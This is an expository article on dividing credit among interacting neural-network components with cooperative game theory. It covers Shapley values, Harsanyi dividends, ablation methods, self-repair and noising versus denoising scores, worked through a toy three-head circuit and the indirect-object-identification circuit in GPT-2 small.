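# Choosing attribution values for interacting components of neural networks

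## Network components as players in a cooperative game

Component attribution assigns each part of a neural network a number for how much it contributes to something the network does. For example, when a language model finishes a sentence with the right name, researchers want to know how to divide the credit among its internal parts. Component attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break trained networks into pieces a person can understand.

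Credit for a network's behavior is hard to divide among its parts because the parts work together. If a behavior needs two parts at once, removing either one destroys the whole behavior, so the two losses add up to twice the original effect. If either part is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the losses add up to zero. Economists face the same problem when people earn money jointly and have to split it. Cooperative game theory offers many rules for the split, of which the Shapley value is the best known. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied that rule to Inception-v3, an image classifier, and treated 17,216 of its filters (units that scan an image for a visual pattern) as the players. Removing the ten filters with the most credit cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters made no difference.

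### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer then adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so a component in layer 8 can use what a component in layer 3 added. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

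Each layer has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a query vector at the position it writes to and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between query and key sets how much weight each position gets. The head then adds up a third set of vectors using those weights and writes the result to the stream. These are called value vectors, but they are unrelated to attribution values. As Elhage and colleagues show, the heads of one layer run independently and their outputs simply add, so it is easy to switch off one head while the others keep working. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads.

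The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which outputs a single number, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Neurons are convenient to study because they are small and easy to list, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers therefore also work with learned features, weighted combinations of neurons that ideally stand for one concept each. They often find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity as a small number of active features. The weights in those combinations are not part of the original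 model, so a feature depends partly on how that training went.

A component can be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a feature, as long as researchers can ablate it separately. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as zero, its average over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. The choice of replacement affects the results considerably.

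### Coalitions, worths and values

A cooperative game has a set N of players and a function v that gives each subset S of the players, called a coalition, a number v(S), its worth. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, defines the worth in the economic setting as the minimum a group can gain without the others' participation. In a network, the players are the components the researcher has picked. To measure v(S), the researcher ablates every player outside S, runs the model on a set of prompts, and records the behavior. Components that are not players keep running in every coalition. The researcher does not retrain the network between measurements, so v(S) measures what the existing network does with S, not what a smaller network could have learned. By convention the empty coalition has worth zero, so if the network still has a nonzero score with all its players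 ablated, that baseline must first be subtracted.

The analyst chooses both the players and the behavior to measure. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), the players are the query, key and value channels of a single head. Each channel can carry information from the original prompt or from a contrasting one, which gives eight coalitions per head. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), the network generates faces, and the worth v(S) is a set of 32 images rather than a single number. Ghorbani and Zou allow the worth to be accuracy, loss, or the gap in performance between demographic groups.

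A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in worth when it joins, v(S with i) minus v(S). Each player has one marginal contribution for every coalition of the others, and these can differ widely. A value, or rule, combines them into a single amount of credit for each player. Usually these amounts must also add up to v(N), the worth of all players together, a requirement that Dehez lists as efficiency. Many rules meet this requirement. With ten players, a rule reduces 1,024 worths to ten numbers, and rules differ in which information they discard.

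Dehez, like much of the economic literature, assumes throughout that games are superadditive, meaning that two separate groups never lose by merging. This is reasonable for people, who can decline to cooperate, but it can fail for network components. If two attention heads can each do a whole job alone, each has a worth of 1, and their joint worth is still 1 rather than the 2 or more that superadditivity requires.

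### The IOI circuit

These ideas are usually tested on a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced the attention heads that carry it out. They measured the behavior mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank some third word above both. The logit difference is useful for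 dividing credit because it is graded, so even a head that helps only a little has a measurable effect.

The circuit, the subset of components said to carry out the behavior, has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
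| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
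| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over name moving when the name movers are gone |

Roughly, a previous-token head first copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to "went" because of the information stored there. Both groups record the position of the first "John". At the end of the sentence, the S-inhibition heads pass this information into the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. It is unclear why the negative name movers have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

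Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They classed the eight strongest of these heads as backups, using a threshold they call arbitrary. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured each backup's effect with and without the name movers. Head 10.2 behaves like a backup, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect either way, so they look more like weak name movers than backups.

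The same paper shows how much a marginal contribution depends on which other components are present, so it has to be stated relative to a particular coalition. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when added to the circuit but lower it by 1.08 when added to an empty network.

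### Three heads

Covering every coalition of the 26 IOI heads would take about 67 million measurements, so this example uses a toy circuit with the features that make attribution difficult. An upstream head U feeds two later heads, a primary head P and a backup head B. Either P or B can write the answer, but neither can do so without the signal from U. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains U and at least one of P and B, and 0 otherwise. In IOI terms, U resembles an S-inhibition head, P a name mover and B a backup name mover, though real heads are never this all-or-nothing.

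| Coalition | Worth | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {U} | 0 | 0 |
| {P} | 0 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 |
| {U, P} | 1 | 1 |
| {U, B} | 1 | 1 |
| {P, B} | 0 | 0 |
| {U, P, B} | 1 | −1 |

P's marginal contribution is 1 if it joins {U} and 0 if it joins any other coalition, including {U, B}, where B already does the job. U's marginal contribution is 1 if it joins {P}, {B} or {P, B}, and 0 if it joins the empty coalition.

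The last column holds the dividends, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1959. The dividend of a set of players is the worth they produce jointly beyond what all the smaller sets among them produce. One can work it out from the bottom up: take the worth of the set and subtract the dividends of every smaller set inside it. Written out in one step, the dividend of a set T is

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S), summed over all subsets S of T,

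where |T| and |S| are the numbers of players in each set. No head achieves anything alone, so the single heads have dividend 0. For U and P the formula gives

d({U, P}) = v({U, P}) − v({U}) − v({P}) + v(none) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1,

and {U, B} comes out the same way. P and B without U produce nothing, hence 0. For all three heads,

d({U, P, B}) = 1 − (1 + 1 + 0) + (0 + 0 + 0) − 0 = −1.

Dehez calls one player necessary for another if the second contributes nothing to any coalition that lacks the first. U is necessary for both P and B, so every set containing P or B but not U has dividend 0. The dividends add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the worth of the full circuit. In general, the worth of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, so the eight dividends carry the same information as the eight worths.

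### Reading the signs

A positive dividend means synergy. U and P together do something that neither does alone, as expected of components in series. A negative dividend means that a set's joint effect is less than the sum of its smaller subsets' dividends. Here {U, P} and {U, B} each have dividend 1, but the whole circuit is worth only 1, so the triple's dividend of −1 cancels the double counting. This is redundancy between P and B, even though the negative dividend belongs to a set that includes U. The pair {P, B} has dividend 0, so computing dividends only for pairs would show two synergies and miss the redundancy. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which applies dividends to the heads of GPT-2, also interprets negative dividends of triples as redundancy, but it defines worth as a quantity called free energy rather than the score of an ablated network.

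Suppression, like redundancy, can make a dividend negative. Suppose head M alone has worth 1, head G alone has worth 0, and the two together have worth 0.4 because G partly cancels M's output. Their dividend is −0.6, even though G could never replace M. A negative dividend means only that the joint worth is less than the sum of the individual worths, so distinguishing redundancy from suppression takes some knowledge of the mechanism.

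*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measured a full game of this kind on ten of the IOI heads, covering all 1,024 coalitions. For each pair, it computed how far the joint effect exceeds or falls short of the sum of the two separate effects when the pair is added to each possible coalition of the other eight heads. It recorded the largest excess as synergy and the largest shortfall as redundancy. When the coalition is empty, the difference is the pair's dividend. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head, which sit in series, averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. The duplicate-token head and the induction head, which give the same signal by different routes, had a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 0.226. Both results match what the wiring suggests. Pairs among the three name movers showed both effects, averaging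 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so the same two heads can evidently reinforce each other in some coalitions and duplicate each other in others.

Some papers apply the same formula to the damage from removing components instead of the worth from adding them, which tends to flip the signs for pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. In the three-head example, removing P or B alone does no damage, but removing both does 1 unit of damage. The pair {P, B} therefore gets +1, so redundancy is positive. Heads in series get a negative value. If U and P were the only two heads, removing either or both would do 1 unit of damage, so the pair would get −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure damage from removal. They found negative interactions for all 36 pairs that join an S-inhibition head to a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token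 head, and read them as serial dependence.

### Two heads that the worths cannot tell apart

The example so far does not specify what P and B do when all three heads are running. Suppose that B writes the answer only when the residual stream does not already contain it. Then, in the intact network, P writes the answer and B does not. Anyone observing the heads would call P the name mover and B the backup.

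The table of worths doesn't show that P writes and B is the spare, because every row stays true if P and B are swapped. A network in which B writes and P is the spare has the same eight worths, as does one in which both heads write at half strength and each doubles its output if the other is missing. Dehez calls two players symmetric when they contribute equally to every coalition, and P and B are symmetric in all three networks. A rule that uses only the worths and gives symmetric players equal credit must therefore give P and B the same share, whichever of them is writing.

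Giving P and B equal shares is not obviously a mistake. If we want to know which components the network could do without, P and B are equal, because the network can lose either one as long as it keeps the other. If we want to know what produced the answer on this particular run, P did and B did not, so equal shares look plainly wrong. Philosophers of causation call such cases preemption, a term that Mueller and colleagues mention in connection with attention heads that compensate for ablated ones. A rule that separates P from B would need information that v does not contain, and anyone proposing it would have to justify treating two players differently when every coalition gains the same from either.

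## What removing a component means, and what single removals miss

To fill in a table of worths for a real network, a researcher first has to decide what ablating a head means. This decision comes before the choice of attribution rule, because different ablations give different tables and a value can only divide what the table contains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate a component's whole output or only one of its connections, what to replace it with, at which token positions, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the behavior remains after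 ablating everything outside it. Miller and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores partly reflect the experimenter's choices, because the ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform.

### What goes in the component's place

Zeros are the simplest replacement, but an output of zero has no special meaning for most components, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, rate averages as slightly more principled. Zeros also change the size of the residual stream. Just before the model computes the logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by its size. If ablating a head shrinks the stream, LayerNorm amplifies what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested how often this shrinkage occurs for one late head of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on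 the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been pushing that logit up.

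Mean ablation removes what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps what stays constant, so a researcher can disrupt name moving without disrupting the model's grammar. However, the average may be an output the component never produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example of Neel Nanda's in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the center of the circle, which no prompt produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that mean ablation can push a model into unfamiliar states, but defends the method because it finds much more complete circuits than swapping in outputs from another prompt.

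Prompt-swap ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt, detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that make the answer a country. The second prompt must therefore be chosen as carefully as the replacement. In the IOI task, one can exchange the two names or use three unrelated names so that none repeats. With unrelated names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that induction head 5.5 had the second-largest effect of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. With exchanged names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26, presumably because the repeated name is then in the same position in both prompts.

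Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation can do damage by deleting information that later components need or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows how important the component was. They therefore search for the constant output that does the least damage. Every constant deletes the same information about the prompt, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They compared six replacements on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. In the table, a "matched" prompt is the same sentence with unrelated names.

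| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt scores | Damage from the best constant as a share of this damage (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output on another IOI prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over matched prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Output on a matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

So for a typical component, almost nine tenths of what zero ablation measures is spoofing. The gap does not always matter this much. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results on one family of string-editing tasks and different results on another. The best constant also has a drawback for coalition games, because it depends on which other components are removed. Li and Janson could not use it with two popular circuit-search algorithms, which would have needed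 new constants for every candidate circuit. A ten-player game would need new constants for up to 1,024 coalitions.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. Suppose a component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. The midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 favors neither answer. They assign a replacement r the dose

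λ = 2(m − r) / (a′ − a).

The intact activation has dose 1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's activation −1. Zero ablation has dose 2m/(a′ − a), which can take almost any value, so someone who zero-ablates ten components and ranks the effects has given each one a different dose. Mean ablation has a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be large for a pair in which a and a′ are close together.

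### Letting later components react

After removing a head, a researcher can let the later components recompute their outputs or hold those outputs at their values from the intact run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting change the total effect in the first case and the direct effect in the second. If LayerNorm's scaling is also held fixed, the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, so the direct effect is the removed head's own contribution to the answer's logit.

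The two methods give opposite results on the three-head example. In one version, P writes the answer, and B writes it only if the residual stream does not already contain it.

| Head removed | Loss if later heads recompute | Loss if later heads keep their intact outputs |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

If we recompute the later heads after each removal, removing U eliminates the answer because both later heads lose their signal. Removing P has no effect, because B writes the answer when it is missing from the stream. If we instead hold the later heads at their outputs from the intact model, removing U has no effect, because P still writes the answer. Removing P then eliminates the answer, because B still writes nothing.

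In a network where B writes and P is the spare, recomputing gives the same 1, 0, 0, but holding the outputs gives 0, 0, 1. Holding the outputs therefore shows which head was writing, which the table of worths does not. But it gives no credit to U or to any other head that works only through later heads. McGrath and colleagues note that a component at an earlier token position cannot have a direct effect. The duplicate-token heads of the IOI circuit, which operate at the second "John", would therefore always score zero.

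One could hold outputs fixed for every coalition, not just for single removals. A coalition would then be worth 1 if it contains P and 0 otherwise. This game has no synergy or redundancy, so the Shapley value and most alternatives would give the same credits of 0, 1, 0. The choice of game would therefore determine the credit, whichever of these rules was used.

One intermediate option, path patching, changes only what one chosen later component receives from the ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to separate two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it.

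### Preemption and self-repair

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. As with P and B, this is preemption, in which one sufficient cause produces the effect and prevents another from producing it. If both rocks hit at once, philosophers call it overdetermination. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw looks irrelevant if we only ask what would have happened without it.

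Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption. He expects single ablations to find the head that normally performs the task but to miss the backup until that head is removed. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. In the three-head example, B replaces P completely, so removing P alone has no effect either. Overdetermination might be harder to find because there is no known head to remove first, but Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. Components that do the same job usually add to each other's effect, so ablating any one of them alone still has an effect.

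*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's remedy of holding part of what actually happened fixed during the test. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. Similarly, if we hold B at its intact output, removing P changes the network's output.

Mueller adds that single removals can also miss a component that strongly affects another important component but has little effect on the output. For example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller reexamined a published circuit that continues numbered lists in a small model, Pythia-70M. When he measured effects on one of the circuit's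 internal features instead of on the output, he found detectors for numbers and for increasing sequences that the original circuit had missed.

McGrath and colleagues made the first broad measurement of backup behavior. Using a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla type and 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the answer's logit fell by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. Without compensation, it should have fallen by at least that much, and further if later layers relied on the removed output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute considerably more to the answer's logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP blocks also compensated. They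 normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout and still had backups, so dropout cannot be necessary for them. McGrath and colleagues also raise the question that matters for attribution, whether the responsible component is the layer that produced the answer in the intact network or the layers that compensate when that layer is removed.

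Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads, on ordinary training text and in several families of models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head writes 0.5 toward the correct token and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. LayerNorm alone offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough indication. This part of self-repair requires no backup from other components. Removing the head shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

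Suppression accounts for another part of the self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. This often improves the prediction. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, however, the word that the name movers predict is the right answer, so suppressing it reduces the logit difference. When the name movers are removed, there is less to suppress, and the logit difference partly recovers. The two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair after all three name movers are ablated. A researcher who sees a small loss from removing a name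 mover may therefore conclude that it has a substitute, when part of the reason is that the negative name movers are suppressing the right answer less.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general comes from connections that are already active in the intact network. They used true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and varied the dose to one or two neurons that carry more than half of the model's verdict. Most of the later units they tested responded in proportion to the dose, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should respond little at first and then sharply. Of the 81 units, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to the dose, and the paper calls these counterweights. Another 16 reinforced the signal. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded in proportion to the dose, and all seven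 were counterweights. This is good evidence against a switch in these cases, but it comes from two narrow tasks. It also leaves open whether one mechanism can explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

Opposition between components is common in intact networks too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighboring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven open model families, though not in GPT-2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. Direct effects can therefore credit a component for output that the next layer erases.

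Self-repair seldom hides a component's effect completely. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that even if 70% of a large effect is repaired, the remaining 30% may still stand out. This remainder is often enough to decide whether a head belongs in a circuit, but it is less helpful for dividing credit among heads, because the fraction repaired varies between them.

### Two scores for the same head

A researcher with a clean and a corrupted prompt can test a head in either direction. Noising puts the head's corrupted output into the clean run and measures how much of the behavior is lost. Denoising puts its clean output into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behavior returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If a behavior needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore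 it. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the behavior, but noising only one does not break it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the exact relation between the two scores. One can state it as a game with two players, the head H and everything else, R. "Everything else" means all the information that reaches later layers without passing through the head. A player is present if it carries its clean-prompt activity and absent if it carries its corrupted-prompt activity, while later layers recompute from the mixture. To make the empty coalition worth zero, subtract the corrupted run's score from every worth. Then

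denoising = v({H}),

noising = v({H, R}) − v({R}).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

noising − denoising = v({H, R}) − v({H}) − v({R}).

The right-hand side is the dividend of the pair {H, R}, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction. So noising = denoising + interaction.

Both scores are marginal contributions of H, denoising to the empty coalition and noising to the coalition {R}. The Shapley value averages a player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players can join. Two players can join in only two orders, so the head's Shapley value in this game is

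½ (denoising + noising) = denoising + ½ interaction.

The three heads show how the scores behave. Suppose the corrupted prompt has unrelated names, as in the IOI experiments, so it does not contain the right name.

| Head | Denoising | Noising | Interaction | Two-player Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| P | 1 | 0 | −1 | ½ |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring U's signal in the corrupted run has no effect because P has no correct name to copy, but corrupting U in the clean run removes the answer. Restoring P's clean output in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting P in the clean run does not remove it, because B compensates. B writes nothing in either run. The three Shapley values come from three separate games, one for each head, so they need not add up to 1, although here they do.

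P has a denoising score of 1, although {P} has worth 0 in the coalition table, because denoising inserts the output P computed in the clean run, where it received U's signal. In the table, P has to run without that signal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a head's clean output reflects clean versions of everything before it, so denoising can attribute the effects of earlier heads to a later one.

### How the scores rank real heads

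Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each pair was a clean prompt and the same sentence with three unrelated names. They ran every patch in full instead of estimating its effect from gradients. The table gives averages for seven heads in logit difference, and the last column is the mean of the two scores.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction | Mean |
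|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 0.60 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 0.55 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.27 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | −1.43 |

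Head 9.9 has the highest denoising score in the model, 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run has an effect of only 0.294. In a two-player game between this head and everything else, its Shapley value is the average, (2.575 + 0.294)/2, or about 1.43. Its Shapley value among all 144 heads is a different quantity, because that game includes all 2¹⁴³ combinations of clean and corrupted states for the other heads, while the two-player game always switches them together. The scores also vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

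Noising underrates the name movers and the backups that resemble them. Head 9.9 ranks first by denoising but 12th by noising, and 9.6 falls from second to 142nd, so the model seems to do better without it. Four backup name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising underrates the early heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by noising, but only 5.5 is by denoising, at 19th. Restoring one of these heads on its own has little effect because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the circuit to use.

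The disagreement depends strongly on the prompts. For a grammar task in which the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads have a correlation of 0.996. For IOI, the correlation is 0.919 with exchanged names but 0.509 with unrelated names. For a task in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, it is 0.513. In larger models the correlation can fall close to zero, to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

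Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this pattern by proving that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves everything else, and the curvature of the map from the residual stream to the measured behavior. The first two are small when the prompts are similar. If the later layers only add up the effects of the head and everything else, the interaction is zero no matter how different the prompts are.

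Such addition is common in networks made with Tracr, which are popular for testing. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know exactly how each network works. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component and any pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if some operation combines the patched component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example when it compares two counts. Where there is no interaction, noising, denoising and their mean are identical, so a good result on these programs is little evidence of how well a method handles backups or suppression.

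### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against removing the interaction, even though it distorts the ranking by noising, because each way of doing so has a drawback. Using denoising alone discards the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing very similar prompts makes the interaction small but also hides the induction heads. Testing all combinations of heads would separate the effects properly but is not feasible in a large model. They propose reporting the interaction next to the score, as epidemiologists do. In one study they cite, drinking alcohol was linked to more infections with a stomach bacterium in younger adults and fewer in older ones, so an average effect would describe neither group.

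In the IOI circuit, a head's interaction partly indicates its role. It is negative for the name movers and for most backups that resemble them, and positive for the S-inhibition heads and the heads before them. But there are exceptions. Head 10.2, which behaves like a backup, has an interaction of only −0.07, while head 10.10, which does not, has −0.37. Negative name movers have a positive interaction, like the early heads, even though they hurt performance on the task. The interaction also doesn't identify which other components are responsible for it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating groups of them. For an unfamiliar circuit, the interaction is mainly a sign that single-head scores depend on which other components are active, and that ablating heads in groups may be worthwhile.

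The two-player Shapley value includes half of the interaction but does not report it separately. Heads 8.6 and 10.0 both get 0.60, yet head 8.6 has no positive effect on its own, and corrupting it in a clean run does more damage than corrupting any other head. Head 10.0 helps in both settings. To identify heads that work only together with others, a reader needs both the score for each head on its own and its score in a clean run, or one of these scores and the interaction.

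## The Shapley value and its axioms

With two players, the Shapley value averages two marginal contributions, one for each order in which the players can join. Lloyd Shapley's rule, published in 1953, extends this to any number of players. Put the players in some order, switch them on one at a time, and credit each with the change in worth when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders of the n players:

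φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(players before i, with i) − v(players before i)], summed over all orders.

The three heads can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | U | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U, B, P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P, U, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, U, P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, P, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

U gets the credit unless it joins first, and P gets it only if it joins after U and before B.

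Different orders often put the same players before i, so the Shapley value can also be computed by summing over coalitions. The marginal contribution of i to a coalition S that lacks i has weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. *ShapleyOG* (2026) notes that these weights give every coalition size the same total weight. One can therefore average a player's marginal contributions within each size and then average the results. P contributes 0 to the empty coalition, ½ on average to one-player coalitions (1 to {U} and 0 to {B}), and 0 to {U, B}, so its Shapley value is (0 + ½ + 0)/3 = 1/6. Each very small or very large coalition has a large weight because there are few coalitions of its size. In a ten-player game, a player's contribution to the empty coalition has 126 times the weight of its contribution to any one four-player coalition.

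The Shapley value also has a simple form in terms of dividends. Each set T splits its dividend d(T) equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

The two forms agree because a set's dividend enters the worth when its last member joins, and each member is last in an equal share of the orders. In the three-head example, {U, P} and {U, B} have dividend 1 and the full set has dividend −1, so

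φ(U) = ½ + ½ − ⅓ = 2/3,

φ(P) = φ(B) = ½ − ⅓ = 1/6.

The last term is a little odd because the Shapley value assigns U a third of the −1, even though the −1 comes from P and B duplicating each other and nothing can replace U.

### Why four axioms leave one rule

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(N), the worth of all players together.
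- **Symmetry:** two players that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition of the others get the same credit.
- **Null player:** a player that changes the worth of no coalition gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each player's credit in it is the sum of its credits in those two.

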